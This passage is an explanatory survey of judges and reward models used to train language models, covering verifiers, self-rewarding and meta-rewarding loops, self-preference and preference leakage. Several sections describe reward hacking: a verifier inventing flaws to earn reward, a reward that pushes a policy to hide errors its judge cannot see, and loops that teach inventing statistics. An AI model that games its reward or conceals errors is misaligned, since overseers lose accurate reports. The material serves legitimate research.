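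The same underlying model runs the agent and marks the criteria, so the agent and the grader are likely to share blind spots. But task outcomes determine which criteria count, and the system keeps a change to the harness only if it improves results on separate validation tasks. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the system averaged 53.7% on unseen tasks, against 49.2% for the best competing method. The competing methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from updating the rubric.

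### The judges of Kimi K2 and DeepSeekMath-V2

Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model with a judge, called the K2 critic, that it kept updating during training. For prompts with no checkable answer, such as creative writing, the critic compares the policy's responses in pairs against several rubrics, and the resulting ranking becomes the reward. Moonshot first trained the critic on preference data. During reinforcement learning, it updated the critic on the policy's latest attempts at problems with checkable answers. Because K2 judges its own outputs, the system lies between using a separate reward model and using a single model as both policy and judge.

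The critic's new labels are therefore correct, but they cover checkable problems, while its verdicts decide subjective ones. Moonshot argues that better judgment on checkable problems carries over to subjective ones. Practice at spotting wrong integrals may make a critic more careful in general, but it provides no labels for subjective qualities, such as whether a poem is dull.

DeepSeek's verifier for mathematical proofs is a clearer case of retraining. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first had mathematicians score model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, then used reinforcement learning to train the verifier to match those scores. The verifier could still earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier, again starting from expert labels, to check whether the reported flaws were real,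 and added its verdict to the verifier's reward.

The judge (the verifier) and the policy (the proof generator) are unusually closely related in this system. In each iteration, the generator starts from the verifier's weights and trains on the verifier's scores. From the second iteration, the verifier starts from a checkpoint that combines proof generation and verification.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so the researchers automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every flaw the verifier reports. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a real flaw, the proof gets a 1. The system discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. In the last two iterations, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

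Repeated analysis works well for flaws that the verifier sometimes catches. If each analysis has an independent 20% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that 16 analyses all miss it is $0.8^{16}$, or about 3%. As with DeepSeek-V3's majority votes, repetition does not help with a flaw that the verifier never recognises. The next verifier will then train on the flawed proof labelled as perfect.

The generator's reward can spread the same blind spot. The generator also grades its own proof, and its reward, leaving aside a check on format, is

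$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the generator gives itself, and $m$ is the quality of its self-analysis. If the verifier finds a fatal flaw, so that $s$ is 0, a generator that admits the flaw can earn 0.24, while one that claims the proof is perfect earns nothing. This encourages honesty as long as the verifier is right. But if the verifier misses the flaw and $s$ is 1, admitting it earns 0.76 and claiming perfection can earn the full 1. Training then discourages the policy from reporting an error that its judge cannot see.

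The final results suggest that such errors did not come to dominate training. Human experts found that the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. Shao and colleagues also state that the automated labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but this does not show how often the verifier approved a wrong proof.

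### The risk of shared shortcuts

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reward hacking (the exploitation of flaws in a reward), argues that updating the evaluator keeps it accurate as the policy changes. The main danger it identifies is that the two may settle on "shared shortcuts rather than the intended objective" if they adapt to each other without outside grounding. The survey therefore recommends co-evolution only with external preference data or with an evaluator trained to oppose the policy. Its evidence for this danger is URPO, in which one model is both policy and evaluator, so it does not directly show what happens to a separate reward model.

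The video experiments in *CORE* come closer to a direct test. The reward model is a small set of layers on top of the generator's own network, and Su and colleagues retrained those layers on the generator's latest clips. In one version, the generator was trained simply to reach a high score, and retraining the reward model did not prevent a collapse in motion. The motion measure fell from 90 at step 300 to 19 by step 750. With a higher learning rate, it fell to 17 by step 450.

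The full method changes the generator's objective so that a higher score brings no further benefit once a clip scores as well as a matching real clip. A second term keeps the features of generated clips close to those of real ones. At step 600, the motion measure was 87. Since Su and colleagues changed only the generator's objective, the result suggests that fresh training data for the judge may not be enough, and that the policy may need an anchor too. The full method's average over six measures was higher than the original generator's because of the extra motion, but image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.4.

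Retraining also doesn't fix errors that staleness didn't cause. *RLVP* (2026) used the policy as its own critic to detect rule violations. On tasks where every attempt failed, the critic caught every violation that a rule-based check caught, but it also raised false alarms about 6% of the time. The policy learned nothing useful from the critic, although the rule-based check worked in every run. A frozen copy of the critic failed in the same way, which suggests that the false alarms caused the failure, not the critic's changing weights.

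### Training the reward model against the policy

In adversarial training, the reward model learns to mark down whatever the policy is currently using to gain reward. A simple version is a game over one quantity, which the policy $\pi$ tries to raise and the reward model $r$ tries to lower:

$$\min_r \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y^*}\,[r(y^*)]$$

Here $y$ is a response from the policy and $y^*$ is a trusted response, such as one written by a person. Suppose trusted responses score 2 on average, and the policy raises its own score from 1 to 3 by inventing references. The next reward model update lowers the scores of the policy's responses relative to the trusted ones. Invented references make the two easy to tell apart, so the reward model stops rewarding them. The policy then has to find another way to score well, and the process repeats until, ideally, the easiest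 way left is to write better responses. Wang and colleagues describe one such method, APO, which alternates the two updates without needing new human labels at every step.

Adversarial training always labels the policy's newest response as the worse of the pair, whereas Mutual-Taught always labels it as the better. Both labels are assumptions that can be wrong. Mutual-Taught rewards an exploit when the policy has found one, and adversarial training penalizes a real improvement when the policy's responses have become better than the trusted ones.

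The adversarial version has another weakness. A reward model can win by learning to recognise the policy's style, without learning anything about quality. *CORE*, which also trains its reward model to rank generated clips below real ones, addresses this by adding real clips that people had labelled as poor. Its reward model minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\ell(x^+) - \ell(\hat{x})\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma\big(\ell(x^+) - \ell(x^-)\big)$$

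where $\ell$ is the reward model's raw score, $x^+$ is a good real clip, $\hat{x}$ a generated one and $x^-$ a poor real one. The first term alone could teach the reward model to detect generated video. Both clips in the second term are real, so the only way to reduce it is to learn what makes one better than the other.

With text, an adversarial critic can also invent faults, as DeepSeek's verifier could before its researchers added the meta-verifier. In RLAC, which Kim, Khalifa and colleagues discuss as earlier work, the critic proposes the most likely ways a response has failed, and an external verifier checks whether it did.

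## One model as both author and judge

A separate reward model falls behind the policy unless developers keep retraining it. If the policy grades its own responses, each update to the policy also updates the judge, so the judge can't fall behind in the same way. But the judge then shares the policy's factual errors. Self-grading can still help, as it did with frozen copies, and it could help more if the model became a better judge as it trained. Several methods try to improve the model's judging during training, and they differ mainly in where they get the information to do so.

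### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta, and two small sets of seed data. Both came from Open Assistant, a public collection of prompts with responses that people wrote and ranked. The first set, 3,200 prompts with their top-ranked responses, taught the model to answer. The second, 1,630 examples, taught it to judge. Open Assistant has rankings but no written verdicts, so a model trained on the first set wrote the verdicts, and the researchers kept those that put the responses in the same order as people had. Fine-tuning on both sets produced the first model, M1. Each round then went as follows:

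1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of the seed data.
2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each response three times out of five, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The average is the response's score.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form a DPO pair. If their scores are equal, the algorithm discards the pair.
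5. DPO on these pairs produces the next model, which does the writing and grading in the next round.

If the four responses average 4.33, 4, 3.33 and 2.67, the first becomes the chosen response, the last becomes the rejected one, and the other two go unused. The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average response length |
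|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (seed data only) | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 characters |
| M2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 characters |
| M3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 characters |

The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments of responses to AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts. Agreement is the share of response pairs that the model's scores ranked the same way people did.

GPT-4 clearly preferred the later models, but length may explain part of that. M3's responses were more than twice as long as M1's, and Yuan and colleagues note that length is known to correlate with estimated quality. They also rated responses to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and the later models again did better. This supports GPT-4's ordering but doesn't rule out length as a cause. The models improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning, which they take as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use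 knowledge it already has.

The evidence that the judge improved is weaker. A model trained only on the answering examples agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs. Adding the judging examples, which were filtered using people's rankings, raised this by 13.6 percentage points. The two rounds of self-rewarding that produced M2 and M3 added only 1.7 and 1.3 points, and the held-out set had 541 examples, so chance could produce rises that small. Neither round added new judging examples, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the judge improved because the model got better at following instructions in general, including the instructions for grading.

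The agreement test comes from the same source as the seed data, so it favours a judge that has learned Open Assistant's standards. People also wrote the test responses, whereas in training the model judges its own, so the 81.7% agreement rate does not show how often the judge approves the policy's mistakes. Estimating the judge–truth gap would require checking the policy's own responses in each round. Two rounds are also too few to show whether the judge would keep improving, level off or get worse.

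The model was also not the only judge used in its training. Every 200 steps, Claude 2 compared the model's latest responses with the previous ones on 253 prompts, and the researchers used the results to decide when to stop training and so which version of each model to keep. Claude 2 did not label any of the training pairs.

A later comparison suggests that the seed data matters. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran the self-rewarding loop on Qwen3-8B without any seed data. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell slightly, from 52.4% before training to 51.3% after. However, Qwen3-8B was already a capable assistant, so it had less to gain than a base model.

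### Judging the judgments

The self-rewarding loop trains the model to write better responses, but only the seed data trains it to grade them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, a meta-judge, to train the model's grading. The meta-judge compares two of the model's judgments of the same response and picks the more accurate one. All three roles use the same weights.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. In each round the model wrote seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every response 11 times. The average grades determined the DPO pairs for writing, much as before. To keep responses from growing longer, the algorithm chose the shortest response among those with nearly the best score and rejected the longest among those with nearly the worst.

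To build the grading pairs, the algorithm picked the response to each prompt that had the most varied grades. The meta-judge compared the judgments of that response two at a time, in both orders, and the algorithm converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The highest-rated and lowest-rated judgments became a DPO pair, which trained the model to write judgments like the higher-rated one.

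Over four rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The ordinary self-rewarding loop with the same length control reached 35.5%, so training the judge added about 4 points.

The meta-judge adds no outside information, because it has no answer key or human labels and sees the same response and rubric as the judge. It can still detect that a judgment awards a point the rubric does not support, or that the reasoning contradicts the score, which can make the grading more careful. But suppose a response gives the wrong date for a treaty, and nine of the 11 judgments accept the date while two question it. A meta-judge that also treats the wrong date as correct will count the two objections as mistakes, and DPO will make such objections rarer. DeepSeek's meta-verifier for mathematical proofs had a similar role, but its training started from expert labels.

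The judge's agreement with human rankings fell from 63.2% before the first round to 57.7% after it, rose to 66.6% after the second, and then fell to 63.4% and 63.0% after the third and fourth. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they attribute the later decline to the growing difference between the model's responses and the human-written ones in the test. In another test, the model picked the best and worst of seven of its own responses, and the researchers compared its choices with GPT-4's judgments. Excluding ties, agreement rose from 73.5% to 79.3%, but it also reached 78.4% in the loop without a meta-judge.

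The meta-judge also developed strong biases. It chose the judgment with the higher score in 63% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the second. When two judgments gave the same score, it chose whichever came first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. Training on these choices raised the judge's average score for responses from the original Llama model from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. That model did not change between rounds, so the increase came from the judge.

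Scores crowded near the maximum leave little room to separate a good response from a very good one. This crowding, rather than generosity itself, is the problem for DPO, which uses only the order of the scores. The researchers found that the crowding made improvements harder to detect, and that the position bias hindered progress in the third round.

### When the chosen and rejected responses converge

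The chosen and rejected responses can also become too similar. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the self-rewarding loop on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score both sets of responses. Over the rounds, the difference between their scores shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two grew more alike. The researchers attribute this to reinforcement learning, which tends to make a model's responses less varied.

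The gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how each pair changes the weights, shows why this matters:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log p(y_w) - \nabla \log p(y_l)\big]$$

Here $\hat r = \beta[g(y_w)-g(y_l)]$, the difference in growth that appears in the DPO loss. The bracket contains two directions in the space of the weights, one that raises the probability of the chosen response and one that raises the probability of the rejected response. If the two responses are near paraphrases, the directions almost cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the length of the bracket is at most

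$$C\,\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the internal representations of the two responses and $C$ is a finite number that depends on the pair. The proof assumes that each response has its own representation and that the gradient changes smoothly from one representation to the next. As the representations converge, the update shrinks toward zero and training stalls. In terms of the generation–verification gap, $\mu$, the typical difference in quality between the policy's responses, is disappearing. A judge that had become worse at telling good responses from bad would also narrow the score difference, so GPT-4o-mini's scores alone cannot separate the two causes.

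The remedy is to take the rejected responses from the past and the chosen ones from the future. In each round:

1. The current model and the original fine-tuned model each write seven responses to every prompt, and the current model grades all 14.
2. The current model's best response becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses.
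4. If the current model scores one of these above the chosen response, it takes that response's place.
5. The current model trains on the upgraded pairs to become the model for the next round.

Two rounds of this method use about as much compute as four rounds of the ordinary loop. They raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 to 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for the ordinary loop. Most of the gain came from the old responses, since a version that used them without the future model reached 29.1% after four rounds. The 70-billion-parameter Llama benefited little, reaching 33.7% compared with 32.9%.

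A stronger contrast doesn't make the labels more accurate. The method tends to pair a new response with an old one, so it comes close to Mutual-Taught's assumption that newer responses are better, although here the judge can still prefer the older response. If the current model has learned both to pad its answers and to reward padding, the original model's shorter answers will contrast sharply with its own, and DPO will push harder toward padding.

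Wang and colleagues also replaced the 8-billion-parameter policy's own judgments with those of Auto-J, a separate judge model. The 6-billion-parameter version of Auto-J gave results similar to self-judging, and the stronger 13-billion-parameter version gave better ones, both in the ordinary loop and in the new method.

### Two judges inside one model

A model trained with DPO can judge two responses either by answering a grading prompt or by comparing their growth $g(y)$, which acts as an implicit reward. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three rounds of the self-rewarding loop on Mistral 7B and compared the two verdicts. On new pairs, the verdicts disagreed 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% of the time in the three rounds, close to the 50% expected if both were random.

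The disagreement was almost as high, between 48% and 50%, on pairs the model had just trained on. On those pairs the implicit reward mostly repeats the training labels, which the previous model had supplied. So after one round of training, the new judge's verdicts differed from its predecessor's on about half of the pairs. Zhou and colleagues consider that the new judge may be better and the old labels wrong, or that the judge may not have improved as expected. In either case, the loop trains on many wrong labels.

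Their remedy penalizes disagreement between the two internal judges and runs DPO only on the pairs where both agree. They report a 14% improvement in the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. The filter probably works by removing noisy labels. It cannot remove an error that both judges make, and because the penalty also pushes both toward confident predictions, they may become more confident in that error.

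### URPO and the value of preference data

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), short for unified reward and policy optimization, continues to train the model as a judge on external labels. It trains one model with a single GRPO loop on three kinds of task. For mathematics and code problems, a program checks the answer. For preference data, the model scores several existing responses whose ranking is already known. For open-ended prompts, the model writes eight responses, then scores all eight in a single prompt, and those scores become the rewards.

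On the preference data, the reward is Kendall's $\tau$, which compares the order of the model's scores with the known ranking:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{sign}\big[(s_i - s_j)(g_i - g_j)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses, $s_i$ is the model's score for response $i$, and $g_i$ is larger for responses placed higher in the known ranking. Each pair the model orders correctly adds 1 to the sum, and each pair it orders wrongly subtracts 1. Suppose the correct order from best to worst is A, B, C, and the model scores them 8, 9 and 3. Only the pair A and B is in the wrong order, so the sum is 1 and $\tau$ is 1/3. $\tau$ is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a fully reversed one.

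For the first 100 steps, the model trains only on preference data and checkable problems, so that it has some ability to judge before its verdicts count. Lu and colleagues also removed the penalty that normally keeps a policy close to its starting point.

They tested the method mainly on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. For comparison, they trained a separate reward model on the preference data alone, froze it, and used it to train another copy of the policy. The main results, with different mixtures of data in equal proportions, were:

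| Training data | RewardBench (judging) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (answering) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.22 | 41.61 |
| Separate reward model and the policy trained with it | 83.55 | 42.24 |
| Preference data and checkable problems | 85.15 | 31.43 |
| Preference data and self-judged prompts | 84.70 | 43.11 |
| Checkable problems and self-judged prompts | 62.39 | – |
| All three | – | 44.84 |

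The model that scored 85.15 trained on preference data, to learn to judge, and on checkable problems, but never on self-judged prompts. Its lead of 1.6 points over the separate reward model is therefore evidence that practice in reasoning helps a judge, though Lu and colleagues present the score as proof that the internal judge surpasses the reward model it replaces. The model trained on all three kinds of task gave the best answers, but the table of judging results does not include it.

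The 84.70 score is more relevant to self-judging because the model that earned it combined preference data with self-judged prompts. It scored about a point above the separate reward model, so grading its own responses did not visibly make it a worse judge. However, RewardBench uses a fixed set of responses, so it does not measure whether the judge overrates what this particular policy has learned to write.

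Without preference data, the judging score fell to 62.39. The model scored 48.9 on the benchmark's hard chat questions, no better than guessing, and scored lower on safety than the untrained base model. Lu and colleagues conclude that a base model cannot become a reliable judge from its own rewards alone. Wang, Tian and colleagues' survey of reward hacking cites URPO for a different danger, that a judge and policy will settle on shared shortcuts, which this result does not show because the judge never became good.

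URPO keeps correcting the judge against known preference rankings for as long as it trains the policy, whereas Yuan and colleagues used their seed data to teach M1 to judge and then stopped training on it. However, URPO's preference data ranks existing responses from public datasets, not the policy's newest ones. If the policy finds a new kind of flattering but empty answer, there may be no preference example that penalises the judge for scoring it highly.

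### Judging data with and without an answer key

*SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) gets its judging labels from the policy's latest responses. The model answers questions with known answers, and a rule gives each response a reward of 1 if its final answer matches and 0 if not. GRPO trains the policy on those rewards. SPARK then turns the responses, which most methods discard, into three kinds of exercise for the same model: deciding whether a response is correct, picking the better of two responses, and correcting a wrong one.

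Because the labels come from the answer key, the judge learns about the policy's current mistakes. This addresses both the staleness of a separate reward model and URPO's reliance on older responses, but only where an answer key exists.

In the method Liu, Zang and colleagues define, the policy's reward comes only from the rule, although they describe a feedback loop in which a better judge gives the policy better rewards. The judge can help the policy only through the weights they share, or after training, when the model checks and revises its own answers. An error in the judge therefore can't become a reward for the policy, which removes the main danger of self-judging but also much of its purpose.

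The model became a better judge. For the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, the average of its overall and mathematics scores on RewardBench 2 rose from 45.3 to 57.3. Training on the problems alone left it at 44.4, so the gain came from the judging exercises. For a version of Qwen that also handles images, the average on reward benchmarks rose from 42.0 to 54.1, but training on the problems alone had already raised it to 50.0. All the judging exercises were mathematical, but the benchmarks also cover other subjects, so the gains give some support to Moonshot's argument that judging skill carries over from checkable tasks to subjective ones.

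Liu, Zang and colleagues also had the original image model, without further training, check its own mathematical answers and revise those it judged wrong. Its average accuracy fell from 49.1% to 39.9% because it rejected too many correct answers and replaced them with worse ones.

SERL has no answer key, preference data or seed data. The model writes four responses to a prompt and compares every pair four times, twice in each order, which makes 24 judgments. A response's reward is the number of comparisons it wins divided by 24. Only wins over responses of similar length count, and a shorter winner gets slightly more credit. The judge's reward for each judgment depends on whether it matches the overall ranking that the 24 judgments produce together:

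$$R_J = \text{sign}\big(R_A(\text{winner}) - R_A(\text{loser})\big)$$

where $R_A$ is the reward of each response. A judgment earns 1 if its winner also ranks higher overall and −1 if its winner ranks lower. GRPO trains the model on both kinds of reward at once.

SERL amplifies the majority opinion of the starting model, whichever it is. Suppose one of the four responses contains an invented statistic. The response wins nine of its 12 comparisons, in which the judge misses the problem, and loses the other three because of the statistic. It ranks first, so the three judgments against it earn −1 and the nine in its favor earn 1. The policy learns to invent statistics, and the judge learns to stop objecting to them. If the judge had objected in nine comparisons and missed the problem in three, the same rule would teach both to avoid invented statistics.

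Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 52.4% to 59.9%, but only to 54.5% when Ou and colleagues removed the judge's reward. For this model, the majority judgment apparently matched GPT-4's preferences more often than not. More consistent judgments contain less random noise, which gives the policy a clearer signal even though no outside information has been added.

The evidence has two weaknesses. GPT-4o evaluated the summaries and stories, and the check on its verdicts used GPT-4 Turbo, another OpenAI model. Training was also very short, with most of the reported improvement coming within 48 steps. Rewarding agreement risks collapse, which may not show up in so few steps.

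### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, set out to explain mathematically why these loops improve instead of degenerating. Their model of the loop has no rubric and no written verdict. The reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ in round $t$ is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log p_t(y \mid x)$$

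In each round, the model writes $n$ pairs of responses, and an update similar to DPO raises the expected reward while limiting how far the model moves from its current version. This makes likely responses more likely. Suppose a model gives a wrong treaty date a probability of 50%, the right date 30% and another wrong date 20%. With $\beta$ set to 1, an exact update squares each probability and rescales them to add up to 1. After one round, the first wrong date has a probability of about 66% and the right date 24%. After two rounds, they have 87% and 11%.

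The theorem describes how fast this happens. Let $y_t^*(x)$ be the most likely response to prompt $x$ in round $t$. Three quantities describe the model's confidence:

- $\kappa_0$ is the average over prompts of $1/p_0(y_0^* \mid x)$, so it is large when the starting model is unsure.
- $c$ is the lowest probability the model gives to its own top response, on any prompt in any round.
- $\gamma$ is the smallest difference in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up, again on any prompt in any round.

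After $T$ rounds, with probability at least $1-\rho$,

$$\Pr_x\big[p_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{a + b_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad a = c^{-1/2}, \qquad b_T = \sqrt{\kappa_0\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{1-T}}$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ omits constants and logarithmic factors, including one that depends on the failure probability $\rho$. The theorem assumes that the network can represent the policy that optimizes the update's objective, that $\beta$ is no larger than roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, and that $c$ and $\gamma$ stay above zero throughout training.

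The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own favourite response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. A small value means that the model is nearly certain on most prompts. The inequality guarantees growing confidence but not true quality, because it includes no correct answer or human preference. A model that is 99% sure of the wrong date satisfies it as well as one that is 99% sure of the right date. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference". They describe the later rounds as efficient statistical learning, but the model still learns to favour its own top response.

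Even as a statement about confidence, the theorem is weaker than it looks. Fu and colleagues interpret $b_T$ as the effect of a poor starting model, which fades exponentially with more rounds. By their definitions, $b_T$ is never larger than $a$, because $c$ is the minimum over all rounds, including the start, and so $1/c$ is at least $\kappa_0$. The sum $a + b_T$ therefore always lies between $a$ and $2a$, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

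The bound is also very loose for long responses. If the starting model gives each token of its likeliest response a probability of 0.9, a response of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.00003, which makes $a$ at least 190. With 5,000 pairs per round, $\delta$ at 0.1 and $\gamma$ at 1, the right side is about 27 before including the omitted constants, and an upper limit on a probability is uninformative above 1.

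Greater confidence improves a model whose most likely answer is usually right. If the right date had started at 50%, the same two rounds would have raised it to 87%. This may explain why rewards based on a model's own probabilities can work for reasoning. Fu and colleagues cite results in which such rewards beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. The evidence is less encouraging for open-ended tasks. When Ou and colleagues tested RLSC, a method that rewards confidence, Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 ended at 52.1%, about where it started.

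The theorem also does not apply directly to Yuan and colleagues' loop, where a written verdict against a rubric sets the reward. A model can give a response a high probability and still grade it poorly when asked. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the prompted judge and a reward computed from the same model's probabilities disagreed on about half of all pairs, which suggests that this difference is large in practice.

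## Errors that judge and policy share because of their common origin

A judge and a policy with a common origin can lack independence even before the first round of training, through favouritism or shared mistakes. In favouritism, the judge scores a response higher because the judge or a related model wrote it, which can decide between two responses even when both are correct. A shared mistake is one the judge would also have made, so the judge will miss it whoever wrote the response, and disguising the author does not help the judge catch it.

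### Self-preference and its proposed causes

When self-preference extends to related models, researchers call it family preference. A family usually consists of models from one developer with similar architectures and overlapping training data.

Models may prefer their own text partly because they recognize it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that the better a model was at telling its own text from other text, the more strongly it preferred its own.

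A judge could also favour familiar text without recognising its author. A language model tends to assign higher probability to text from itself or a close relative. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured this in four families of open models. Judges gave the tokens of a response from their own family an average probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for responses from other families. When the researchers added this difference to a statistical model of the verdicts, the estimated effect of family fell by 61% but remained significant. They do not claim that familiarity causes the preference, since a judge may assign a text high probability and rate it highly for the same underlying reason. Settling the question would require an experiment that changes how predictable a response is without changing its quality.

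Common training data is a deeper cause because it can produce both familiarity and shared mistakes. Two models trained on the same web pages will assign high probability to the same phrasing and may also have learned the same false claims.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model whose only link to it is having been trained on its text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of pretrained Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the fine-tuned models against each other on two sets of chat prompts, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

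Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student trained on model $i$'s answers. The preference leakage score for a pair of models simplifies to

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-W_{ij}}{W_{ii}+W_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj}-W_{ji}}{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}\right]$$

Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student in 40%. The first fraction is (60 − 40)/(60 + 40), or 20%. If there are no ties, the second fraction is also 20%, and so is the score. Both judges see the same responses, so if they give the same win rates, the score is zero, even if one student is much better.

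For the Mistral students, the score averaged 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The score depends on the difference between two judges, so it can't show which one is biased. Both high scores involve Gemini, so Gemini might account for most of the bias. The score near zero doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama are impartial, because two judges with the same bias would also agree.

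Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judges were related to the models that wrote the training data, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families:

| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer was itself trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer was itself trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
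| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers wrote the data for a new Mistral student, so the judge's preference for its own style persisted almost intact through an extra generation of training. In the fourth row, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the last row, the judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are also weaker models. Noisier verdicts would pull the win rates closer together, so the drop to 2.8% may not be entirely due to the judges' more distant relationship. The whole decline also comes from one pair of models, the one with the highest score among the Mistral students.

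Most of these students learned by imitating whole answers, whereas a judge in reinforcement learning usually supplies only verdicts. To test something closer to that case, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on human-written data, then had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between pairs of responses and trained the student on those choices with DPO. The score was 5.2%, so verdicts alone can pass on some of a judge's preferences, though the effect was far smaller than with imitation.

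Recognition does not explain the leakage well, because the judges did about as well as chance when asked to identify their own students' responses. The text did contain identifying features, since a small classifier trained to tell the three students' responses apart was 82.4% accurate. In a later test with Gemini 2.0 in place of Gemini 1.5, another model rewrote the responses to remove stylistic features while keeping their meaning, and the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting had almost the same effect.

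A separate test used human labels to compare how often GPT-4 wrongly preferred a response from one of its students with how often it wrongly preferred the other response. The difference was 17.8 percentage points. Paraphrasing did not reduce it (18.7 points), but adjusting GPT-4's scores using a held-out set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

### Separating favouritism from quality

A judge may prefer its own responses because they are better. If a strong model gives the better answer in 80% of comparisons with a weak one and votes for itself 80% of the time, its votes show no overall bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested this on tasks with known answers in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025). Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of that preference matched a real difference in correctness. Harmful self-preference, where the judge favours its own wrong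 answer, persisted mainly on questions the judge had answered badly.

For open-ended tasks, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to control for quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers, and three trained people rated each answer on the same criteria. Leaving out a constant for each criterion and random error, the researchers modelled the score that judge $j$ gives an answer as

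$$\tilde{S} = a_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own}] + \lambda_j\,[\text{family}]$$

Here $S$ is the average human rating, $a_j$ is how lenient the judge is, and $\beta_j$ is how closely it follows the human ratings. $[\text{own}]$ is 1 for the judge's own answers and 0 otherwise, and $[\text{family}]$ is 1 for answers from other models in its family. Self-bias is $\gamma_j$, the extra score a judge gives its own answer over an equally good answer from an unrelated model. For example, if two answers both have an average human rating of 0.5, a judge with $a_j = 0$, $\beta_j = 0.8$ and $\gamma_j = 0.25$ scores its own at 0.65 and the unrelated model's at 0.40.

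The actual biases were much smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers by roughly 0.02, on a scale where most average scores were between 0.9 and 1. That is still about the gap between the two models' scores, so it could change which one ranks higher. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families.

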